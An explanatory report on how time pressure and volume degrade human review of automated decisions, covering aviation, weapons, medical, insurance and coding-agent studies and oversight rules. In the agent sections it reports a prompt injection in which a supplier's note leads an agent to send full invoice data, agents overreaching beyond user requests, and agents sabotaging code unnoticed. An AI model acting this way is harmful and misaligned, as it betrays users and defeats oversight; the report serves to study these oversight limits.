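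Nobody could have reviewed trades arriving at about 1,500 per second, but 45 minutes was long enough to shut the system down. Each minute of diagnosis cost about $10 million. The staff tried to fix the problem while the system was running and removed the new code from the seven servers where it had worked correctly, which made those servers send unintended orders too. Starting about an hour and a half before trading began, the system had also sent 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

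The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March it hit a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the plane had not answered the electronic check that identifies friendly aircraft. A person approved the launch. On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready, but the system was in automatic mode and fired by itself.

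The Patriot crew that hit the Tornado was in the loop and the battery that hit the F/A-18 was effectively on the loop, but both relied on the same kind of mistaken classification. The first crew could have withheld approval for the launch, but it had little time or independent information to challenge the classification. The officer in the second case apparently did not realise that readying the launchers would be the last human action before firing.

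In 2005 a task force of the US Defense Science Board reported that Patriot was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If each sortie had passed a battery once and the system had mistaken one in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so only 18% of alarms would have been real. Crews needed to recognise false alarms, but the British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that their training had concentrated on recognising threats.

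## Does machine advice help a person who is short of time?

The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had a classification from a machine and little time to check it. People in this position are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available information shows it is wrong. They may act on a bad recommendation, or do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Anchoring is a more general tendency to stay too close to the first information one receives. If a machine estimates a crowd at 5,000, someone who would have guessed 2,000 may settle on 4,000.

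*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By these definitions, a person who always follows an aid over-relies on it whenever it is wrong. Always following it may still be the best way to use it if the aid is right more often than the person is.

### Advice about two aircraft

Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021), in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, measured how advice affects fast decisions. They tested 24 students and community volunteers, who each made 2,400 decisions over two days. Each time, two aircraft at the same height flew towards a crossing point, and the participant had eight seconds to say whether the aircraft would come within five nautical miles of each other. For half the decisions, a recommendation appeared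 next to each aircraft, and it was right nine times out of ten.

| | Correct | Average time for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 89% | 2.0 s |
| Correct advice | 94% | 2.1 s |
| Wrong advice | 73% | 2.5 s |

Correct advice made people more accurate but no faster. Wrong advice made them less accurate, and those who got the answer right anyway took almost half a second longer. The people who gained most from correct advice also tended to lose most from wrong advice. They seem to have differed mainly in how much weight they gave the advice, not in how well they could tell good advice from bad.

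Strickland and colleagues explained these results with a linear ballistic accumulator that has one total for "conflict" and one for "no conflict". Advice could speed the growth of the total it favours (excitation) or slow the growth of the opposing total (inhibition). Suppose two aircraft are in conflict, the "conflict" total grows by 2 units a second, the "no conflict" total grows by 1, and the threshold is 4. Without advice, the person correctly answers "conflict" after two seconds. The table shows what happens if advice changes one of the rates by 0.5.

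| Advice and how it works | Growth of "conflict" | Growth of "no conflict" | Time to answer "conflict" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 s |
| Correct, by excitation | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 s |
| Correct, by inhibition | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 s |
| Wrong, by excitation | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 s |
| Wrong, by inhibition | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.7 s |

Inhibition reproduces the pattern in the experiment. Correct advice widens the gap between the totals, which prevents errors but saves no time, while wrong advice narrows the gap and delays the correct answer. The fitted model showed strong inhibition and only weak excitation. Inhibition also provides a safeguard, because it cannot push either total to the threshold, so the person still has to look at the aircraft to reach an answer.

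This safeguard may depend on the incentives. The penalty for accepting wrong advice was nine times the penalty for rejecting correct advice, and the instructions warned participants that it was much larger. The participants were also not air traffic controllers. The eight-second limit put them under little time pressure, since they missed it on fewer than one decision in 500. The experiment is good evidence about quick decisions, but it does not show what happens when people have less time than they need.

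A follow-up by Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022), *Automated decision aids*, compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time. People mostly treated the weaker aid as an adviser, but they counted the stronger aid's recommendations directly as evidence. The more they trusted an aid, the more they did this. According to *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, people generally rely on inhibition when an aid is no better than they are and begin to use excitation when it is better. Excitation is a sensible response to a better aid and can save time, but it also weakens the safeguard, because advice that counts as evidence can bring a person closer to an answer before they have looked properly.

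Advice may save more time when the hard part is finding what to look at. Strickland and colleagues' task involved no searching, but they expect that people would decide faster with an aid that reliably showed them where to look. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that valid cues from a machine made people more efficient, especially on difficult problems. The gain was less clear when reliable and unreliable aids alternated unpredictably.

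### Before or after one's own answer

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested stronger time pressure in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Their participants, recruited online, prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a page of logical rules to each alien's symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, a valid but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. Some participants saw an AI recommendation with a short explanation before answering, while others saw it only after answering and could then change their answer. The AI's recommendations scored 0.70 on average. Under time pressure, a 60-second timer counted down for each alien and turned red when it ran out, though people could still answer.

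In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without the timers. Over-reliance here means the share of the AI's wrong or inferior recommendations that people matched.

| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 | 0.51 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
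| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

Time pressure clearly increased over-reliance when people saw the advice before answering. When they had to answer first, the increase was smaller and could have been due to chance. Some matches between people's choices and bad advice must have been coincidence, because a person can choose an inferior medicine without advice. People without advice did much worse when they hurried, so part of the increase may reflect mistakes people would have made anyway.

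Under time pressure, people scored about the same whether they saw advice before or after giving their own answer, but seeing it first saved 14 seconds per puzzle. At these rates, a person would earn about 22 points in 20 minutes with advice first, 17 with their own answer first and 14 with no advice. Seeing advice first is therefore better when there are many similar cases and no single mistake matters much. When one mistake could be a disaster and there is time, it may be worth taking the extra 14 seconds to answer first.

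The best time to show advice also depends on the person. People who over-relied on advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half. On hard puzzles under time pressure, they scored about 55% when they saw advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. The others did about equally well either way. These comparisons were exploratory, and short personality questionnaires did not reliably identify who would over-rely.

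An earlier experiment by the same researchers suggests that habits formed under pressure can persist. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Over-reliance on advice shown first rose only from 0.51 without a timer to 0.56 with one, which was not statistically significant. One reason may be that people kept working the same way after the timer was removed. Those who started without a timer were much faster in their second untimed block, which followed a timed one. Practice with the puzzles probably explains some of that speed, but employers may still be wrong to expect staff to check advice carefully again as soon as a busy period ends.

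### Pathologists with ten seconds

Volunteers on a website have no professional knowledge to help them resist bad advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, and did so again two weeks later with an AI system's estimates on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

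The researchers measured reliance by how far each final estimate lay along the way from the expert's original estimate to the AI's:

reliance = |final − original| / (|final − AI| + |final − original|)

An expert who first said 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and then said 30% would score 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The increase is statistically significant but small, and the measure may exaggerate it. An expert who ignored the AI but happened to say 25% the second time would still score 5/(5 + 15) = 0.25. Hurried estimates are likely to vary more, which could raise the score even if the AI had no more influence than it did without the countdown.

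The AI helped overall. Without it, the experts' average error was 13.6 percentage points, rising to 15.3 under time pressure. With it, the average error was 11.7 points, rising to 12.2 under time pressure. Experts who had the AI but only ten seconds were therefore more accurate than experts who had no AI and no time pressure. But the AI round always came second, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

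The AI also led to some new errors. Certain genetic tests need at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold can affect a patient's care. Rosbach and colleagues found that in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%, an expert moved from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong side after following the AI's advice. In another 29, the advice led an expert to move from the wrong side to the correct one. On this measure, the advice did slightly more harm than good, even though it reduced the average error.

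Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but the errors were larger, averaging 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Each condition had only 19 cases, so the difference is uncertain.

More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a similar effect of expertise in education. When participants saw only the AI's label, people recruited online gave wrong answers on 76% of the questions the AI got wrong, and tutors still did so on 66%.

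### Does pressure always increase reliance?

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how time pressure affects reliance on machine advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Stephen Rice and colleagues, which found that people relied more on automation when time was short, and a 2022 study by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey, which found that they relied on it less. In 2022 Charvi Rastogi and colleagues had people predict students' performance with help from an AI. More time made it easier for them to move away from the AI's prediction and use their own knowledge. In a 2023 study by Shiye Cao and colleagues, people answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation. According to Swaroop and colleagues, giving them less time to look at the problem had no consistent effect on reliance, but giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced it.

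Anchoring could explain much of this disagreement. Moving away from an initial answer takes time, so people in a hurry would stay closer to the answer they start with. If the machine's advice comes first, pressure should increase reliance on it, as it did for the puzzle solvers, the pathologists and the people predicting students' performance. If their own answer comes first, pressure should make them stick to it, as Cao's participants usually did. Anchoring doesn't explain why over-reliance rose slightly even among puzzle solvers who answered first. Swaroop and colleagues did not separate the time for a first answer from the time for changing it, so their experiment can't show whether anchoring is the cause.

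*Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that software developers with a one-hour limit handed an estimated 45% of the work to AI tools, compared with 31% for those with four hours. The researchers assumed that time pressure increases reliance on AI and used this difference to show that their new measure works, so the result is weak independent evidence for that assumption.

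The timing of help also matters in longer tasks. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people seven documents about a polluted water supply and asked them to argue in an essay whether a town should accept the polluter's offer. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes; people in a pilot study with no time limit took about 20 minutes. Some could use a chatbot for the first third of the time, some for the last third, some throughout and some not at all. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about which sources to trust.

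| Access to the chatbot | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it at the end, many of whom had too little time left to use it well. The lead of those who had it from the start over people with no chatbot could have been due to chance. With 30 minutes, the order reversed. No difference between individual groups was statistically significant, but the overall change in pattern was. People who had the chatbot throughout remembered less of the documents than people without it.

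The chatbot was GPT-4o, which is far weaker than current models, so the amount of time people need before working independently is better has probably changed. Starting from a summary should still do little harm to someone who has no time to read seven documents, but it may lead someone who has the time to stop thinking too early.

### When checking makes things worse

Whether to follow advice or check it depends on how often the machine is right and how good the check is. Suppose the machine is right with probability r. A person who checks the advice gives the right answer with probability c when the machine is right, and with probability w when it is wrong. Their expected accuracy is

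r × c + (1 − r) × w

while the accuracy of following the machine outright is simply r. In the aircraft experiment, r was 0.90, c was 0.94 and w was 0.73, so the expected accuracy is 0.90 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.73 = 91.9%. This is slightly better than the aid's 90% or the participants' own 89%.

Now suppose that people check in a hurry, so that c falls to 0.90 and w to 0.50. These values are invented, but it is plausible that hurrying lowers both. The table applies hurried and unhurried checking to machines of different accuracy.

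| Machine's accuracy, and accuracy of following it outright | Checking as in the experiment | Checking badly |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 88.8% | 80.0% |
| 90% | 91.9% | 86.0% |
| 95% | 93.0% | 88.0% |
| 99% | 93.8% | 89.6% |

If a machine is 90% accurate, following its advice without checking is four percentage points more accurate than checking it in a hurry. In 1,000 decisions, the hurried checker corrects 50 of the machine's 100 mistakes but changes 90 of its 900 correct answers to wrong ones. Checking would improve this person's accuracy only if the machine were less than about 83% accurate. For the participants in the aircraft experiment, the threshold is about 92%.

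If the machine is much more accurate than the person, checking its advice helps only if the person rejects very few correct recommendations. For example, when a machine is right 99% of the time and the person catches 73% of its mistakes, checking improves accuracy only if the person rejects fewer than about one in 135 correct recommendations. In practice, these rates would change with the machine's accuracy, because people rely more on a more reliable aid. They would accept more of its correct recommendations but catch fewer of its mistakes.

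People can improve on a machine that is more accurate than they are if they are good at the cases it gets wrong. In an experiment described in *Automation*, people were right 84% of the time without an aid and 89% with one. The aid was 88% reliable, so they added almost nothing to it. Yet people without the aid were right 97% of the time on the events where it failed. Someone who followed the aid whenever it was right and used their own judgement whenever it was wrong would have been right more than 99% of the time. That is an upper limit, because nobody knows in advance which events the aid will get wrong, but the aided participants were far below it.

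Checking a machine's advice can help more when the machine is often wrong. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) showed 46 people X-rays with advice about whether a bone was broken, and prompted them to hurry at unpredictable moments. The advice was right about 65% of the time. People accepted 82% of the correct advice and 26% of the wrong advice, so their accuracy was about 0.65 × 0.82 + 0.35 × 0.74 = 79%, compared with about 65% if they had accepted all of it. They took 90 milliseconds longer when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI instead of other people, but they were just as likely to agree with it. In the model, the delay was explained by a higher decision threshold, meaning that people needed more evidence before they decided.

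### Rare but costly mistakes

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but some do more harm than others. Accepting a machine's mistaken "no conflict" could lead to a collision, while rejecting a correct one might only mean an unnecessary turn. Suppose a machine is 99% accurate, and that rejecting a correct recommendation does one unit of harm while accepting a mistaken one does 50. In 1,000 decisions, following the machine outright means accepting ten mistakes, which do 500 units of harm. The hurried checker accepts only five, which do 250 units, and rejects 99 correct recommendations, which adds another 99. The total is 349, so by this measure even bad checking is better than none. Checking does more harm than not checking if accepting a mistake is less than about 20 times as bad as rejecting a correct recommendation.

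This assumes that the hurried checker still catches half the mistakes when they make up only 1% of cases. That may be optimistic, because people tend to miss a larger share of the things they rarely see. If the checker caught only one mistake in ten, the total would rise to 9 × 50 + 99 = 549, and following the machine outright would again be better.

Checking also takes time, and the aircraft experiment suggests that it takes longest when the machine is wrong. Suppose a late decision is as bad as accepting a mistake. Hurried checking's advantage over following the machine is 500 − 349 = 151, and each late decision reduces it by 50. The advantage therefore disappears if checking makes four decisions in 1,000 too late.

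## How many machine decisions can one person review?

A decision can also come too late because the reviewer is still busy with earlier ones. Suppose a reviewer needs one minute per item on average, and so clears 60 items an hour, with random arrivals and review times as in the queueing model for alarms. If λ items arrive per hour, the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is

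60/(60 − λ) minutes.

| Items arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time from arrival to completion |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 42 | 70% | 3.3 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 10 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes |
| 60 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

Raising the arrival rate from 54 items an hour to 57 doubles the delay. At 60, the reviewer could keep up only if exactly one item arrived every minute and each took exactly a minute to review. In practice there are quiet spells, and the reviewer can't use them to get ahead because the later items haven't arrived.

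If 90 items an hour arrive, a reviewer who keeps taking a minute over each will have about 240 waiting after an eight-hour shift. The reviewer could instead work faster, but bringing the average delay back to ten minutes would require clearing 96 items an hour, or 37.5 seconds per item. Everyone can see a backlog, but a hurried approval looks the same in the records as a careful one, so hurried reviews are probably the more common result.

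In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI system had graded, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline cases.

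The effect of a backlog depends on whether machines wait for approval before acting. With a human in the loop, each machine stops until its decision is approved, so the queue can never be longer than the number of machines, but some of them stand idle. With a human on the loop, machines act without waiting, so the decisions at the back of the queue take effect before anyone has looked at them.

### One operator, many vehicles

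Robotics researchers met this problem long before AI agents. In the early 2000s Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and colleagues estimated how many robots one person can run, a number they called fan-out:

fan-out = N/I + 1

where N is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention and I is how long the person needs to deal with it. If a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, one person can run four, attending to each in turn.

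This is optimistic, because it assumes that the robots never need help at the same moment and that the operator always notices when one does. In 2008 Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added these delays to a simulation of drones. The predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%, mostly because the operator took time to notice that a drone needed attention. A cut of that size would reduce the four robots in the example to one. Even when the drones acted by themselves unless the operator objected, the predicted number fell by 36%.

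In 2007, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent new targets. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain pointed to a similar decline among air traffic controllers who handled 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11. They suggested that performance drops when operators are busy more than about 70% of the time.

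The 70% figure is more useful than the number of missiles because a damaged drone needs far more attention than a missile on a planned route. It is only a rough guide, since it comes mainly from one task with three levels of difficulty. For the reviewer working through the queue, it would mean a limit of 42 items an hour instead of 60.

The operator's task also matters. In 2002 Heath Ruff and colleagues had 12 people supervise one, two or four simulated drones. Operators who approved each of the machine's proposals had some clear advantages over those who did everything by hand and those who could only veto what the machine was about to do. With just a few vehicles, approving every action can work well.

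### How long people look at an agent's request

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Many agents ask a person for permission before they act. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how long people spend on these requests and how often they wrongly approve them. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

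In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note led the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asked to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name were fine, so a reviewer would have reason to object only if they knew how the agent had made the file. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

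| What the prompt showed | Median time | Requests per hour at that pace | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 16.3 s | 221 | 55% | 92% |
| Exact details of the action | 23.4 s | 154 | 43% | 90% |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 38.6 s | 93 | 33% | 88% |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 33.2 s | 108 | 24% | 86% |

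People took longer and made better decisions when they had more to read. Another 20 seconds with the short description would have helped much less, because it didn't contain the evidence. The difference in unsafe approvals between the last two prompts could be due to chance. A reviewer who used the log and was busy less than 70% of the time could handle about 65 requests an hour, but would still approve a third of the unsafe ones.

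People without a software background decided faster in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance. The 34 participants who had to approve every action took 142 seconds for all 18, or about eight seconds per action, and blocked 60% of the seven that overreached.

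That score slightly understates how well participants did, because one of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Of the 34 participants, 30 approved the call, perhaps because they were glad of the help. They blocked 68% of the other six actions. In another group, a model approved eight routine actions automatically and left ten to the participants. They spent about 12 seconds on each but did not block more of the unwanted actions, so having fewer requests to review did not by itself make people stricter.

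### When nearly every request is harmless

Participants in both experiments saw unsafe requests often and knew that their job was to judge them. Real users mostly see harmless requests while trying to get something else done. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests.

The approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, but a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does. It is more informative to measure how many dangerous requests people catch.

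Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. This decline resembles alarm fatigue in hospitals.

The company published these results to support a change to its product, which now uses an automated check instead of asking the user each time. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. The drop from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between testers, because people who click quickly get through more requests. But the catch rate was so low that human review would still look unreliable even if the true rate were considerably higher. The automated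 check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review, by their own account, though the share for any single kind was between 21% and 36%. Developers who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code were almost as likely to do this as others (61% against 67%), even though code review can't reveal that an agent has read a password file while working. Those who knew of security incidents involving agents did it more often than those who did not. This may be because they relied on agents more heavily, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used them.

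*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, found that scrutiny varied with time pressure, trust, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action.

### Interrupting instead of approving

A user can also let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong, moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop." Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from the user's message until the agent stops.

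Anthropic takes the increase in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. The increase could also come from longer turns, because an agent that does not stop for approvals works longer each turn and gives the user more time to interrupt. If people interrupt at the same rate per minute and turns become twice as long, the share of turns with an interruption nearly doubles even though nobody is watching more closely. The reasons for interrupting also have little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%).

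The rate is similar outside the company's own data. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with various coding agents from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back in some way in 45.7%, mostly with corrections and reports that something did not work. People evidently notice problems, but usually after the agent has finished, which is soon enough to fix a bug in a draft but too late to stop the agent from deleting a database.

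### Several agents at once

While one agent works, a developer can start another. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several agents. Eight usually ran three at a time. Some developers missed requests for input, lost track of which agent was doing what, or struggled to resume work after an interruption.

The fan-out formula gives a similar number. Half of all turns in Claude Code last less than about 45 seconds. If a person needs 33 seconds to respond, as with the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, fan-out is 45/33 + 1, or 2.4. The match is partly luck, because checking finished code can take much longer than answering a permission request.

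Long and colleagues then had 16 developers work on short coding tasks with and without a tool that helped them plan the work and showed which agent needed attention. The maximum number of agents a developer ran at once averaged 3.3 with the tool and 2.3 without it, and developers finished tasks 63% faster with it. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. The experiment did not test how many agents a developer can run before supervision breaks down, so there is still no known limit for agents comparable to the 16 missiles.

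One person cannot read everything that coding agents write. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced text six to nine times as fast as an average adult reads. Three agents together produce it roughly 19 to 26 times as fast. They also cite a figure from Anthropic that a single task produces about 3,200 words, which would take more than 13 minutes to read at 238 words a minute. In an experiment they describe, 94% of more than 100 developers failed to notice that an agent had sabotaged their code. When a monitor explicitly warned developers, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

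### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argued in August 2026 that these problems get worse over time, because supervising agents damages the abilities that supervision requires. They build on Bainbridge's argument about industrial automation and extend it in roughly five steps:

1. To catch an agent's mistakes, a person needs attention, knowledge of the task and a willingness to question a fluent answer.
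2. Agents work faster than people can follow and ask for approval repeatedly, so people stop reading closely.
3. People who hand their work to AI practise it less and lose the skill to spot mistakes. Beginners may never acquire it.
4. Better agents need correcting less often, so people have less reason to look.
5. If developers train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and these make careful review harder still.

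The paper only reviews other people's research. The second step is well supported, including by the testers who rarely refused a dangerous command. For the third step, Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people who used AI thought less critically, and one in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. But the essay writers were not supervising an agent, and weaker connectivity during an easier task does not show that they had lost an ability.

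The conclusion that "oversight degrades the overseer" is therefore an inference from the effects of using AI to the effects of overseeing it. The fifth step is more speculative. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential" and support it with related findings, for example that users prefer and trust models that flatter them.

Tiredness is different from loss of skill. A reviewer who misses more after 50 requests may recover by the next morning, but a programmer who has not written code for two years may no longer recognise a bad design. The evidence on agents mostly concerns tiredness and habit within a session. To test for loss of skill, researchers could plant the same kinds of mistake in agents' work over a year and compare how many are caught by people who only supervise and by people who also keep doing the task by hand.

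Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. The distinction is fair, but it shows that adapting will be harder, not that people will fail.

### Insurance claims at 1.2 seconds each

The best-known example of review in seconds comes from the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation based on internal documents and interviews with former employees. A Cigna system called PxDx compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of treatments the company would pay for, and passed mismatches to company doctors to reject. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average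 of 1.2 seconds on each.

At an average of 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors signed off on claims in batches, about 50 in ten seconds, without opening the files. If so, doctors spent no time reviewing individual files, and the average is the total signing time divided by the number of claims.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system uses simple sorting technology, not AI, to speed up payment for routine, low-cost procedures by checking that doctors have submitted the right codes. It added that the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. This answers the charge that a machine withheld treatment, but patients can still be billed. A doctor can't apply medical judgement in 1.2 seconds to the claims that need it, and a doctor's signature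 adds nothing to claims that can be settled by matching codes.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. Their complaint repeats the 1.2-second figure from the investigation, so it is not independent evidence for that figure. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims and allowed others to continue. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' account is true without deciding whether it is.

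### Bombing targets at 20 seconds each

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. According to the officers, the army had checked a sample of the system's results by hand and found that about 90% were correct.

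If that figure is right, about 100 of every 1,000 people the system marked were not militants. Checking that a target is male would not show which of the marked men were mistakes. A person can read about 80 words in 20 seconds, which is not enough to weigh the evidence against someone.

The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and its own rules. The two accounts conflict on what officers did. The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous officer describing his own work, so it is weaker evidence than Cigna's records and can't serve as an average for the army. But the army's verification rule is not evidence that busy officers followed it.

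### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act says that providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
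- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Article 26 of the Act also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

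These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Act's list includes pricing and risk assessment in health insurance but does not mention the handling of private insurance claims. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes.

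Neither article specifies how much time a reviewer must have or how many decisions one person may review. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that such rules in general specify what overseers must do but barely address whether they realistically can. A regulator could still argue that a system allowing no more than 1.2 seconds per output breaks Article 14 because nobody can interpret an output correctly in that time, but whether a court would agree is unknown.

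US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Operators must have training and an interface they can readily understand, with clear ways to switch functions on and off. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Because it applies to weapons, it probably does not cover software that only suggests targets to analysts.

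The directive sets no minimum time for review either, but one of its definitions comes close to requiring one. It defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one that lets the operator step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". To do that, the operator needs time to notice the problem, understand it and act. Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive waives this requirement for some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, which are also the attacks that leave the operator the least time to intervene.

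## What helps when time is short, and what does it cost?

An organisation can train people for short deadlines, give them better displays, or change the system so that they have more time or fewer decisions to make. Of the three, researchers have tested training in the most controlled experiments, though often on tasks much simpler than the decisions it is meant to improve.

### Practising under pressure

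In *Stress Exposure Training*, Driskell and Johnston ask the reader to imagine adding up numbers while visitors talk, the lights flick on and off, the phone rings and every error costs money. Someone who has practised only in silence has not learned to do this, so stress exposure training has people practise the task itself under such conditions.

In *Facing the fear*, 17 police officers had three one-hour sessions of shooting practice. Some faced an opponent who fired back with painful soap cartridges, while the rest shot at cardboard targets. At first, both groups shot worse at a live opponent than at cardboard. After the sessions, only the cardboard group still shot worse at a live opponent.

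Low, Sandercock and colleagues (2020), in *Pressure Training for Performance Domains*, combined 14 studies of practice under pressure, ten from sport and four from policing, with 394 participants. People who had practised under pressure did better in a pressured test than people who had practised the same skill without it, by 0.85 standard deviations, or 0.67 without one extreme study. At 0.67, the average person who practised under pressure does better than about three-quarters of those who practised without it. But people took the test soon after training, usually under the same kind of pressure they had practised with, and only one study checked whether the benefit lasted. In most of the tasks, such as putting a golf ball or hitting a target, people also already knew what to do.

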